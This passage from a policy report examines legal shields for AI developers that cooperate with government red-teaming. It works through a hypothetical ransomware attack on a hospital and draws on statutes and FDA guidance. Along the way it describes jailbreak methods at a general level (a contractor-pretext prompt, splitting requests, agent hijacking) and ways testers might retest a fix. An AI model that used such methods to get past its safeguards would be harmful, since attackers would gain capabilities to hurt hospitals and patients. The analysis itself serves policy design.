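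Developers therefore have reason to fear findings, but there is little evidence that this fear changes what they do. The doctrine is clear enough that any competent lawyer would raise the risk, and the pleadings against OpenAI show that plaintiffs will use whatever safety material they can get. In public, though, companies have mostly commented on liability in general. Anthropic told NTIA that making developers solely responsible for all potential harms could hinder progress, and Google DeepMind asked for clearer rules on liability for misuse. OpenAI's 2025 proposal to the White House came closer to addressing findings, but it spelled out no protection against their use in court. Neither the companies' comments nor the lawsuits show a developer turning government testers away because of what they might write down.

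## What could a shield cover?

A shield could do as little as keep the testers' report secret or as much as block every lawsuit over the model. The six forms below run from narrowest to widest, and lawmakers have already enacted something like each one for another purpose. To compare them, suppose the attack cost the hospital $20 million and, without a shield, a jury that had read the report would find the developer careless and make it pay the whole sum.

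### Confidentiality

The narrowest shield keeps the finding from the public but does not affect the hospital's lawsuit. Congress included this protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to tell the government and one another about computer attacks and security weaknesses. The law requires officials to withhold "without discretion" what companies share from anyone who requests it under federal, state or local freedom of information laws. A company does not give up trade secret protection or legal privilege by sharing. Officials may use the material only for listed purposes, such as identifying a security weakness, preventing a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, and prosecuting certain crimes.

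The 2015 act protects information that a company gives to the government. A CAISI finding passes from the government to a company, so a shield for developers would have to mention findings expressly. Adding them might change little, since existing exemptions already let officials withhold most of CAISI's records from people who request them. The main change would be that officials could no longer choose to release a finding.

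The hospital's lawyers would still get the report in discovery, and the developer would still pay the $20 million. The public would hear of the finding only if it came out at trial, so other hospitals would get no warning before then. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, another law that protects what companies tell the government, offers a partial remedy. It lets officials warn companies or the public about a threat if they hide who reported it and any sensitive business details (U.S. Code, 2024). An official who discloses protected information without authorisation commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

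The 2015 act may not last. It lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026 (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026), and Senator Rand Paul has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to address free speech. The current extension expires on 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035, but in early November the Senate had not started debating its own version (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 2026).

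An expiry date matters to a developer because lawsuits often come years after a test. The 2015 act continues to protect information that companies shared before a lapse. A shield for findings would need a similar clause, or a developer that allowed testing this year could lose its protection before anyone sued.

### An evidence bar

A shield could keep all of the testers' report out of evidence, or only part of it. The U.S. Code has had a full bar of this kind for air-accident investigations for decades. No part of an accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) "may be admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages" over anything the report mentions.

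The federal regulation *§ 835.2 Definitions* (eCFR) limits the rule to the report in which the Board gives its determinations, including the probable cause. Lawyers can still use the investigators' factual reports, so a jury can see their measurements even though it can't see the Board's conclusions. Companies that take part in an investigation sign an NTSB form acknowledging that factual information from it may end up in litigation.

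Under the same rule for AI, the hospital could show the jury the date of the test, the contractor story and the code that the model wrote. It could not show the testers' opinion that the safeguards were weak, or their advice to build stronger ones. These facts would still prove what the developer knew, so with its own expert to explain why the repair was inadequate, the hospital would probably win and the developer would pay the $20 million.

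The NTSB publishes its conclusions, and airlines and manufacturers accept this partly because plaintiffs can't use those conclusions as evidence in suits for damages. CAISI could publish its findings under the same rule, and the public might then learn more than it does now. The rule would not protect a developer from a state attorney general seeking penalties, because that is not a suit for damages.

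Congress went much further in a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks and ransom payments. Under that law, as set out in the U.S. Code, nobody can put such a report in evidence, obtain it in discovery or otherwise use it before any federal or state court or regulator. The ban also covers records that a company made for the "sole purpose" of preparing or submitting the report. The company's other records remain open to discovery.

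If this rule covered findings, the hospital would never see the testers' report. It could still get an engineer's email asking whether three weeks was long enough to fix the contractor problem, because the engineer wrote it as part of the job, not to file a report. If the developer kept few such records, the hospital might fail to prove what the developer knew and have to bear the $20 million itself.

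A developer could also abuse a broad bar by giving its own worst test results to the government testers and then arguing that the results had become part of a protected report. The 2002 act guards against this by letting people use information they obtain independently. It is also the closest of these statutes to the proposed shield in one respect, because it keeps information out of civil suits only if the company submitted it "in good faith". The company must also mark the material with a written statement that it expects protection.

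### No regulatory penalties

A shield could stop regulators from fining the developer but leave injured people free to sue. The European Union has enacted such a shield for companies that join a *regulatory sandbox*, where they develop and test an AI system for a limited time under an authority's supervision before putting it on the market. Under Article 57(12) of the EU AI Act, a company that keeps to its agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance "in good faith" will not face administrative fines for breaking the act. If other authorities helped supervise the system and gave guidance on the laws they enforce, the company is also protected from fines under those laws. It remains liable for any damage the experiment does to third parties.

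Authorities keep their other powers. If testing reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the company must adequately reduce it, and the authority can suspend the testing if that is impossible. At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which becomes public only if both it and the company agree. Other regulators must take the report "positively into account" when they check whether the system complies.

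EU member states have until 2 August 2027 to get an AI regulatory sandbox running. The amendments to the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. According to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026), it is open and contested whether sandboxes will deliver either innovation or safety.

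The EU rule would do little for the hospital's developer because the attack came four months after release, when the sandbox would have ended. An American version could also cover the period after release. The hospital would still win its $20 million, and the developer would avoid only a state's penalties. That could save the developer a lot in states that can seek a penalty for each violation, as Florida can. But the public would probably learn less, because investigators who cannot seek penalties have less reason to subpoena a company's files.

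The 2015 act gives companies weaker protection against regulators. It bars governments at every level from using information that companies share to regulate those companies' lawful activities, including through enforcement, though the information can inform new cybersecurity rules. A regulator can still penalise a company if it proves the case with other evidence.

### An affirmative defence

How much an affirmative defence would change the hospital's case depends on what the developer has to prove. In a negligence case the jury already decides whether the developer took reasonable care, so a defence that required a reasonable repair would add almost nothing. The defence matters when a developer can meet the statute's conditions without taking reasonable care. If the statute required only an honest effort, the developer's three weeks of retraining and its filter might be enough, and the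 hospital would not recover the $20 million it otherwise would have.

If the developer failed to prove the defence, the case would continue as if there were no shield. The shield would not reduce damages for a decent but inadequate repair unless the legislature provided for that.

The public could learn a good deal from a trial over this defence, because the developer would have to prove that it responded properly by showing the court what the testers reported and what it did next. Other shields instead reward the developer for keeping the finding quiet. A judge might still seal the parts of the report that would help attackers.

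The closest precedent is the government contractor defence, which began with military suppliers. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a contractor is protected from product liability claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor told the government about any dangers that the contractor knew about but the government did not. Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015) explains how Congress adapted this defence in the SAFETY Act of 2002, which protects sellers of anti-terrorism technology from lawsuits after an attack.

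The SAFETY Act makes the defence much easier to use. The Secretary of Homeland Security reviews the product's design and decides whether it will work as intended and is "safe for use as intended". After approval, the court presumes that the defence applies. Under the U.S. Code's *Litigation management*, a plaintiff can overcome the presumption only by showing that the seller acted fraudulently or with wilful misconduct in submitting information to the Secretary. An injured person therefore cannot overcome it by proving that the product was badly designed.

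Red-teaming could not support such a presumption, because testers who report a jailbreak have found one flaw and have not judged the rest of the model safe. To justify this defence, CAISI would have to certify models, and it would then have a reason to defend its own approval when something went wrong.

### A cap on damages

A cap lets the hospital win but limits what the developer pays. The SAFETY Act (*Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002*) caps liability for a wider group of products than the presumption described above covers. It requires sellers to buy liability insurance and limits their total liability to the amount of coverage the government requires. That amount cannot exceed what private insurers will reasonably sell at prices that don't unreasonably distort the product's price. The act also bars punitive damages and allows compensation for pain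 or distress only to people who suffered physical harm.

Suppose the same rules applied to the hospital's $20 million claim, with a required policy of $5 million, and the hospital's own insurer had already paid $8 million. The act deducts such payments from what a plaintiff recovers, so the claim would fall to $12 million. The cap would then reduce it to $5 million, and the hospital would bear the remaining $7 million. The act does not state whether the deduction comes before the cap. If a court applied the cap first, the $8 million deduction would reduce the $5 million to zero, and the hospital would bear $12 million.

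The cap covers all claims from one attack. If the criminal had attacked four hospitals at once, the hospitals and any injured patients would have to share $5 million. The public would learn something from the lawsuit, but with so little money at stake, both sides would have good reason to settle before trial.

The SAFETY Act itself would not cover this developer, because it applies only to technology designed, modified or bought specifically to prevent terrorism or limit its harm. The Secretary of Homeland Security must also determine that the attack was an act of terrorism. But parts of the scheme would suit AI testing. Protection lasts five to eight years and is renewable, and a separate designation gives temporary coverage to products that still need testing, according to Haynes Boone's *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act*. The Secretary must also consider whether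 the seller would probably keep the technology off the market without protection. An equivalent criterion for AI would be whether a developer would refuse government testers without a shield.

### Full immunity

Full immunity would bar the hospital's lawsuit. In the PREP Act of 2005, Congress granted such immunity to makers and distributors of vaccines, tests and treatments for public health emergencies. The U.S. Code's *Targeted liability protections for pandemic and epidemic products and security countermeasures* makes them "immune from suit and liability under Federal and State law" for losses connected with using those products. The Congressional Research Service (2021), which advises Congress, notes that courts have called this immunity "sweeping".

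If AI developers had equivalent immunity, a judge would dismiss the hospital's suit, normally before discovery. The hospital would bear the whole $20 million. Its lawyers would never see the testers' report, and neither would the public unless the government published it.

Strongly worded immunity can also cover very little conduct. In the 2015 act, Congress provided that "no cause of action shall lie or be maintained in any court" against a company for sharing or receiving information about cyber threats in line with the act. This sounds as strong as the PREP Act, but the hospital's claim would survive because it is suing over the release of a dangerous model, not over the developer's receipt of a report. The 2015 act also creates no duty to warn or to act on information received, so a developer could receive a finding, do nothing and remain immune from a suit over having received it.

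### What a shield would normally leave out

**Wilful misconduct.** Legislatures rarely protect deliberate wrongdoing, but they can define it so narrowly that the exception hardly matters. The PREP Act's only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The plaintiff must show that the defendant acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew that there was no justification, and disregarded a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh benefit. A developer that ignored the testers' report to keep its release date would be reckless, but its purpose would be to sell a product, so it might well stay immune. The hospital couldn't use the exception anyway, because it suffered no physical injury. An exception for gross negligence or recklessness would remove immunity from the developer that ignored the report.

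**Crimes.** The 2002 act allows officials to disclose protected information to investigate or prosecute a crime. The SAFETY Act still lets victims recover damages from anyone who commits an attack or knowingly helps with it. A developer's shield would not protect the criminal who locked the hospital's records, or an employee who sold him a way past the safeguards.

**Court orders to stop.** Most shields cover damages for past harm. A court may still need to order a developer to withdraw a model or disable a capability, because damages don't protect people from future harm. A shield against damages would not block the nonprofits' suit in San Francisco.

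**Flaws unrelated to the finding.** A finding about hacking should not protect a developer when its model helps someone make a poison. The hospital's case is harder because the criminal's trick used a different vulnerability from the contractor story but led to the same dangerous capability. If the shield covers only the reported vulnerability, the developer gets no protection here, and developers would rarely get any, because attackers will usually find a different trick. If it covers the capability, one filter against one trick could protect the developer from every later suit over attacks on hospitals. How broadly the shield defines the flaw may matter more than whether it is a cap or an affirmative defence.

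A shield should not cover flaws that the developer knew about and kept from the government testers. If the company's own red team had discovered the splitting trick in the spring and said nothing, the company should not benefit from the testers' failure to find it. The *Boyle* defence deals with this by requiring the contractor to reveal known dangers. The 2002 act has a related limit, since giving information voluntarily does not satisfy another law that requires a company to report it.

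### Who can grant a shield in the United States

A federal agency can decide not to use its own powers. The Federal Trade Commission could announce that it will not seek penalties from developers that repair flaws reported by government testers, though a later commission could reverse the policy. CAISI cannot penalise developers, but it can promise confidentiality in its agreements, within the limits of disclosure laws and court orders. Neither agency can waive the hospital's claim, because the hospital is not a party to the agreement and its right to sue comes from state law.

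Barring that claim nationally takes an act of Congress. The Constitution makes valid federal law override conflicting state law, and Congress can bar the claim itself or authorise an official to do so within limits. The Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 2* (2025) explains that the Secretary of Health and Human Services could limit liability for COVID-19 products because the PREP Act authorised him to. A president who tried to give AI developers the same protection by executive order would have no such statute to rely on.

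Congress can also set evidence rules that bind state courts, as it did for air-accident reports. The Supreme Court can amend the federal rules of evidence, but its amendments would not apply in state courts. Companies value federal law because it can override state law. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (Brown, 2026), an article from the law firm Wiley, describes displacing state law as critical to persuading companies that they could share information without facing crippling litigation.

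A state legislature can change its own negligence law and limit what its attorney general may seek. A California shield might not help a developer if a hospital in Ohio sues there under Ohio law. Developers sell the same model in every state, so a state shield would leave them exposed to lawsuits in the other 49.

The government could also leave the hospital's claim intact and promise to pay it, so that the hospital would get its $20 million from taxpayers. A 1958 law that the SAFETY Act mentions lets some agencies reimburse contractors for certain claims by third parties. But that law concerns government contracts connected with national defence, so it may not cover a voluntary testing agreement.

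### Who pays the injured

The most serious objection to the wider shields is that injured people would go unpaid. The developer gets protection and the government gets access, but the hospital and its patients never agreed to the exchange. Rules that bar evidence can have the same effect less visibly, when a person with a good claim loses because they cannot use the best proof.

Supporters of a shield can reply that someone other than the developer could pay. Compulsory insurance, as in the SAFETY Act, guarantees money up to the liability cap. But the act ties that cap to the coverage insurers will sell, which for AI may fall far short of the damage in a catastrophe, as Anthropic has warned. Insurance also pays only people who can still establish a claim, so it would achieve little if developers had full immunity.

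A compensation fund can pay people who have no right to sue. Congress paired the PREP Act with such a fund, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, for people who die or are seriously injured as a direct result of a covered product. Its record is poor. By the middle of 2024, people had filed about 13,000 claims over COVID-19 products, but most were still awaiting a decision and the programme had paid fewer than one in a hundred. Claimants must file within a year of receiving the product and prove causation with strong medical evidence, and they cannot appeal to a court. The programme covers medical costs and lost income, but not pain and suffering or legal fees.

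The United States runs a more generous fund for routine childhood vaccines, the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which has paid more than $5 billion since 1988. A tax on each dose pays for it. Court officials decide the claims, and they presume the vaccine caused any listed injury that appears within a set time.

Neither programme would pay the hospital, because both compensate people, not businesses. A patient whose ambulance went elsewhere would have to show that the delay caused the injury, that the attack caused the delay and that the model made the attack possible. Few patients could do that without the developer's logs, which full immunity would keep them from getting. To pay many of its claimants, an AI fund would need a presumption like the vaccine programme's, for example one that treats the model as the cause of any attack in which investigators find its code. It would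 also need money from developers, and a rule on whether those that repair their flaws pay less.

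## What would count as acting in good faith?

Good faith usually means honesty, which is a poor test of a repair. The engineers who added the filter in the hospital case may have sincerely believed it was enough. If the shield depended on sincerity, lawyers would spend years searching staff messages for doubts, and the developer would not know until the verdict whether it was protected. A workable shield would instead list what a developer must do after a finding, and by when, so that anyone with the file could check whether it had complied.

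Some regulators already make offers of this kind. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, is more lenient with companies that report and correct their own violations. The closest precedent for AI is in medical devices, where outsiders also find security flaws in products that other people's safety depends on.

### The medical-device model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) advises manufacturers on handling security flaws in devices already on sale, such as insulin pumps. Manufacturers must normally report certain corrections to the agency promptly, but for serious security flaws, the FDA does not intend to enforce that duty against a manufacturer that meets four conditions.

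The manufacturer first rates how easily someone could exploit the flaw and how badly a patient could be hurt, on a scale from negligible to catastrophic, which means death. It then decides whether the risk is "controlled", meaning acceptably low, or "uncontrolled". The FDA recommends against using any category in between. In one of its examples, a Homeland Security team tells a manufacturer about an open, unused communication port. The manufacturer finds that an attacker would need physical access to the device and rates the risk acceptable. It closes the port anyway and has no duty to report the change.

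If the risk is uncontrolled, the four conditions apply:

1. The manufacturer knows of no deaths or serious adverse events connected with the flaw.
2. Within 30 days of learning of the flaw, it tells its customers, identifies temporary protections and plans a repair.
3. Within 60 days of learning of the flaw, it repairs it, checks that the repair works and distributes it.
4. It takes an active part in an information sharing and analysis organisation, a group that pools security warnings, and sends the group its notices to customers.

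Both deadlines run from the same day, so the manufacturer has 60 days in all. They remain in the FDA's current copy of the guidance. The FDA tells manufacturers in a cover note to check the guidance against a quality rule that took effect in February 2026, but the note does not change the deadlines. The guidance binds nobody, including the FDA. Congress has since made some of this behaviour compulsory through a legal provision on device security that took effect in March 2023, according to the FDA's *Cybersecurity* page. Manufacturers must now give the agency a plan for finding and addressing flaws after sale, including procedures for disclosing them, as 24x7's *FDA Updates Medical Device Cybersecurity Guidance* explains.

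Two parts of the FDA's model would not suit a liability shield. The FDA only spares the manufacturer a report and leaves patients free to sue, so a shield that takes something away from injured people should demand more in return. The first condition, that there be no known harm, would also make the shield useless, since a developer needs protection only after someone has been hurt. Drafters could instead ask whether the developer knew of any real harm when it chose its repair. If it did, 60 days is far too long to allow for the repair.

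### Six steps for an AI finding

The table adapts the FDA's conditions to a government finding about an AI model. The deadlines are illustrations, and no law sets them.

| Step | What the developer would have to show | Possible deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the finding | A dated reply naming the person in charge | 2 working days |
| Grade its severity | Written grades for ease of attack and worst likely harm | 7 days |
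| Fix or contain it | A record of the change, with temporary limits until it works | Before release, or 30 days if the model is in use |
| Let the testers try again | The testers' written result | Before protection begins |
| Warn businesses that use the model | A notice of the risk and the available protections | 30 days, sooner for severe flaws |
| Report a fix that fails | A new report to the testers, which restarts the process | 3 working days after learning of it |

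The deadlines are shorter than the FDA's because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, as OpenAI did when it repaired ChatGPT Agent in one business day. A device maker may have to update thousands of separate machines.

The hospital's developer repaired the flaw quickly, within three weeks. But as far as we know from the story, it never asked the testers to try again, and their reply would have been the only independent evidence of how well the repair worked. The developer would therefore have no protection under these rules, however sincere its engineers were.

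Warnings are harder. The FDA wants the notice to customers to describe the flaw and its likely effects, any temporary protections, and the work being done on a repair. An AI developer would have to leave out the trick and describe only what an attacker could gain. Even then, a notice to customers would not have reached the hospital, which never bought the model. The FDA's fourth condition suggests a solution. If the developer had also sent its notice to a sharing group for the health sector, hospitals could have learned that a new model was able to write code to lock patient records, and checked their backups.

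The last step stops a developer from relying on an outdated retest. If the company's own logs showed in the second month that users were getting attack code by splitting up their requests, it could not keep quiet and cite a retest it had passed in the first month.

### Why AI findings are harder to close than software bugs

A programmer can fix an ordinary software bug by rewriting particular lines of code and checking them. A language model's refusal to attack a hospital is instead a tendency that training has spread across a vast set of numbers, the model's *weights*. More training strengthens this tendency but doesn't show where it fails.

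Testers therefore have to judge a repair by trying to beat it, and a run of failed attempts proves less than it seems to. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of working, testers would still see 300 fresh attempts fail in a row about 22% of the time (0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22). A criminal who made 200 attempts at the same odds would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Monitoring that banned him after 20 attempts would cut that to about 10%, so catching repeated attempts can matter as much as improving refusals. The real risk is higher than in this example because criminals look for methods that the testers never tried.

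UK AISI worked with OpenAI in the summer of 2025 to find and fix flaws, but it was still finding vulnerabilities in the leading American models in 2026.

Patching the way in does not remove a dangerous capability. The developer can delay the release, restrict who gets access or add safeguards, and these measures differ in how much safety they provide. Delay gives everyone time, but a company that waits alone may lose ground to its competitors. Restricting access keeps the capability away from most attackers while letting defenders use it. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Anthropic gave a preview of Mythos only to trusted partners, who used it to strengthen their defences, and OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. The hospital's developer could have limited help with network attacks to security firms whose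 identity it had checked. It chose the filter, which was the least disruptive option but left the capability within reach of anyone with an account.

Containment can also stop working over time. Other companies can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers, a practice called *distillation*, and the copy may lack the original's safeguards. Just Security reports that a White House official has said the Chinese company Moonshot AI did this to Anthropic's Fable. In mid-2026, UK AISI put models that anyone can download four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability. So when testers find a new hacking skill in a closed model, hospitals may have only about half a year before criminals can download a model with a similar skill.

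Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Filters and monitors on the developer's servers don't protect against misuse of a copy running elsewhere, and anyone who has the weights can cheaply train the refusals away. The developer can therefore keep a dangerous capability from attackers only by withholding the weights. If testers discover the capability after publication, the developer can only warn likely victims and hold back its next model. Testers would have to examine the model before publication and without its safeguards, since that is how an attacker would use it. Drafters would have good reason to deny protection for harm from a capability that competent testing at that stage would have revealed.

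### Four hard cases

**The developer disputes the severity.** The government and Anthropic could not agree in June on how serious Amazon's jailbreak report was, and Anthropic had no neutral reviewer to turn to. The FDA lets a manufacturer rate the severity of flaws in its own products if it follows and documents an established process. That is tolerable because the FDA can enforce its rules against a manufacturer that rates a flaw too low, but CAISI has no such power. A shield could let a developer disagree without losing protection if it gave its reasons in writing and followed the testers' rating until an outside reviewer decided.

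The reviewer would need a standard for cases where nobody can estimate how likely an attack is. In such cases, the FDA accepts a reasonable worst-case estimate, or even the assumption that the attack will happen, though it prefers a scoring system. Assuming the attack would happen is harsh, but it would stop the hospital's developer from arguing that few criminals would think of posing as a contractor.

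The U.S. House's *The FRONTIER Act*, a 2026 bill on the most capable models, sets a much looser standard. It defines an acceptable level of mitigation as one that ensures a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model worth billions to its users could meet that test with the hospital flaw unfixed, because the test compares all of the model's benefits with all of its catastrophic risk. Once red-teamers find a flaw, it is more useful to compare the burden of one more precaution with the harm it would prevent, as Judge Hand's formula does.

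**The developer fixes only the tested prompt.** It could train the model to recognise the contractor story and nothing else. The repair would pass if the testers sent the same messages again. A shield that accepted this would give developers a commercial reason to make the narrowest fix. The testers could leave a few successful attacks out of their first report and use them in the retest. A repair that blocked only the reported attacks would fail. The testers would then have to hand over the remaining attacks immediately, because keeping them secret delays their repair.

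Passing such a test would not guarantee safety, because the withheld attacks would have included splitting up requests only if the testers had thought of it. But a developer that passed, warned the right people and whose safeguards then failed against a new method has the strongest claim to a shield, because it did everything the testers knew to ask for.

**The developer releases the model while the fix is pending.** The FDA's conditions allow a device to stay in use during the 60 days. Patients may need it, and under the guidance a temporary protection should not create more risk than the flaw. Nobody depends on an unreleased model yet, so there is much less reason to release it before it is fixed. A developer could still launch on time if it disabled the dangerous function or limited it to vetted users, but it would lose the shield if it released the full model and promised to fix the flaw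 later.

The rule would need a deadline for the testers too. CAISI has a small budget, so a developer could wait weeks for a retest through no fault of its own. After perhaps 14 days without an answer, the developer could be allowed to use an outside tester approved in advance.

**Nobody knows a fix.** Agent hijacking, the method that CAISI used against ChatGPT Agent, may be an example, since developers can block particular attacks but can't promise that planted instructions will never work. For flaws like this, the FDA lets a temporary protection become the permanent answer if it reduces the risk to an acceptable level. For an AI agent, the developer could require the user's approval before any payment or login, tell customers what risk remains and review the problem on fixed dates. If nothing makes the risk acceptable, the developer should keep the product off the market. Releasing it anyway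 with a frank warning would be honest, but should not earn the developer a shield.

### Who would decide?

A court is arguably the fairest place to decide whether a developer acted in good faith, because the hospital would be a party to the case, its lawyers could question the developer's engineers, and the judge would have no stake in the government's testing programme. But the developer would learn whether its response was good enough only years after choosing it, from a jury that knows how badly things turned out. A shield this uncertain may not persuade a hesitant company to let the testers in.

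The testing body could decide within days, and it already knows the flaw and the repair. But it would have to refuse certificates to companies whose cooperation it needs, and those companies can stop taking part whenever they like. That conflict would exist under any president. A certificate could also imply more than the science supports. A Semafor columnist wrote in August 2026 that there was "little expectation" that anyone could certify an AI model as truly safe.

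In the United States, the testers' independence is now in doubt as well. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November 2026 that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, described a more formal plan in which three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross.

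Cairncross was among the officials who told the centre in June to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In April the White House had forced out the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days, and some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. The next director left after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since.

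Moving closer to the president makes the centre a worse judge, although the Associated Press also reported that some people think the move could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money, which might help it influence policy. The White House could press the centre to deny a certificate to a developer it was fighting, or to approve a favoured company's product so that it could go on sale. Because the centre no longer publishes its reports, neither the company's rivals nor an injured hospital could easily see what had happened. None of the reporting shows that anyone has changed a test result, but a certificate that can defeat a third party's lawsuit needs more protection from pressure than the centre now has.

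An independent auditor would be more independent of the White House but less independent of the company. A House draft in June 2026 would have had CAISI license "independent verification organizations" to audit frontier developers, and would have fined developers $1 million per violation for failing to report the hazards the auditors found, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, still included such reviews but had not had a hearing by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

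In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators such as the nonprofit METR work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. They could notice when a new version of a model reopened an old flaw, which a single government test would miss. But the big AI companies can currently limit evaluators' access or stop using them, and an evaluator whom the company can dismiss has a reason to be lenient. If CAISSI licensed the evaluators, the White House could still influence them.

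The best arrangement is probably for the testers to record the facts and a court to judge them. The testers would sign a short statement giving the date of the finding, its grade and the result of the retest, and an auditor could add whether the repair had lasted. The court would hear from the injured person and then decide whether the facts met the conditions. The developer would know early what the official record contained, and no agency could end the hospital's case by issuing a certificate.

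### How drafters have handled proof

Members of Congress have already had to decide who should prove good faith under a different AI shield, against antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, drafted an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have let AI companies share information about serious security risks and coordinate delays to risky models without breaking antitrust law.

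Latta made good faith an affirmative defence. A company would have to prove "by a preponderance of the evidence", the American term for the balance of probabilities, that it had acted in good faith and exclusively for a listed security purpose, so it would lose if the evidence were evenly balanced. The text does not define good faith, but it requires conduct that a court can check. Companies would have to notify the government in writing before any coordinated delay, and a company that received information would need internal controls to limit the use of that information for other purposes.

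The amendment also gave the government something close to a veto, because the exemption would end if the Attorney General or the Federal Trade Commission determined that the companies were not acting in good faith. A similar clause in a liability shield would let officials take away a company's defence, which is worrying if the White House is feuding with that company.

Five weeks later, Latta and three colleagues from both parties introduced a revised version as a separate bill. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) kept the burden of proof on the companies but dropped the veto. The Attorney General would have to ask a court to stop the conduct, and could win if the companies failed to prove good faith or the government showed that their plan would probably increase the overall risk. The second ground is a useful addition, because well-meaning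 companies can still make things worse. Just Security's contributors, whose institute advised the sponsors, think these limits make abuse highly unlikely.

The House version went to the Judiciary Committee in July, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9914 (119th) Legislative Design*. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, but no version appears to have become law by early December. Antitrust officials from both parties doubt that companies need an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the big companies from competition, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

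The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Sen. Adam Schiff's office lists Google among the bill's supporters, so at least one major developer can accept a shield that makes companies prove their own good faith. The same burden would suit a shield for government findings, because the developer holds the records of what it did. Requiring the developer to act only for security purposes would not suit it, since a developer that repairs a model nearly always hopes to sell it too. A court could ignore that motive and ask to see what the testers reported after retesting the model. A developer that had never requested a retest would fail to prove its defence.

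## Would a shield lead companies to test and fix more, or less?

That depends on what a company has to do to earn the shield. If only a thorough repair counts, a shield can lead developers to test and fix more. If a quick patch counts, they may test more but repair badly. If they get protection just for letting the testers in, they lose their legal reason to repair anything. The economics behind these answers comes mostly from work in the 1990s on pollution and corporate crime, when American regulators were starting to go easier on companies that investigated themselves.

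### Why a company might prefer not to know

In the simplest case, companies want to know how dangerous their activities are. Shavell (1992), *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, models a company that can find this out before deciding how careful to be. The company cares only about its average costs, has no insurance, and does not become easier to sue by investigating. Under strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, it saves a dollar for every dollar of harm it prevents, so it investigates whenever doing so is worthwhile for society.

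Negligence rules encourage testing less reliably. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) explains Shavell's finding that the result depends on the details of the rule. Ignorance is an excuse if a court asks only whether the company was careful given what it knew, but not if the court asks what the company should have found out. American courts do ask this of manufacturers, but a plaintiff may struggle to prove what a test would have shown.

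Shavell's model does not fit government findings, because a finding does make a company easier to sue. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) analyze this situation in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*. They focus on employees who break the law, such as brokers who defraud customers, but argue that much of the analysis carries over to accidents. A brokerage that tapes its brokers' phone calls deters some of them from fraud, so it has fewer frauds to pay for. But the tapes also help prosecutors prove the frauds that still happen. Arlen and Kraakman call the saving the *deterrent effect* and the extra exposure the *liability enhancement effect*.

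In one example, five employees cheat if the firm does not monitor them, and the government detects one case in five, so the firm expects to pay one fine. If the firm monitors, only three cheat, but the government detects half the cases, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. The firm therefore will not monitor, even though monitoring would prevent two of the five cases. Raising the fine gives it even more reason not to, because monitoring adds half a fine to what it expects to pay.

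Unlike the brokerage, an AI developer often doesn't know what its own product can do. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) models a firm in that position, which is unsure what harm its plant causes and can't fix anything until it has paid for an investigation. The investigation also leaves a paper trail, which makes the regulator more likely to discover the harm. The paper's real-life example is the brewer Coors, which found that spilled beer was giving off illegal ethanol fumes. Colorado then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about without the company's review.

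Pfaff and Sanchirico showed that such a firm investigates too little even if the regulator sets fines that lead it to make the right repairs once it has investigated. The firm may discover harms that would cost more to fix than the damage they do, and investigating makes it more likely to be fined for them. It also undervalues the repairs that are worth making, because they spare it fines it would probably have escaped anyway if it had never investigated. A negligence rule removes the first problem, since a firm owes nothing for harms that aren't worth fixing, but the firm still undervalues repairs.

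### Rewards for reporting and repairing

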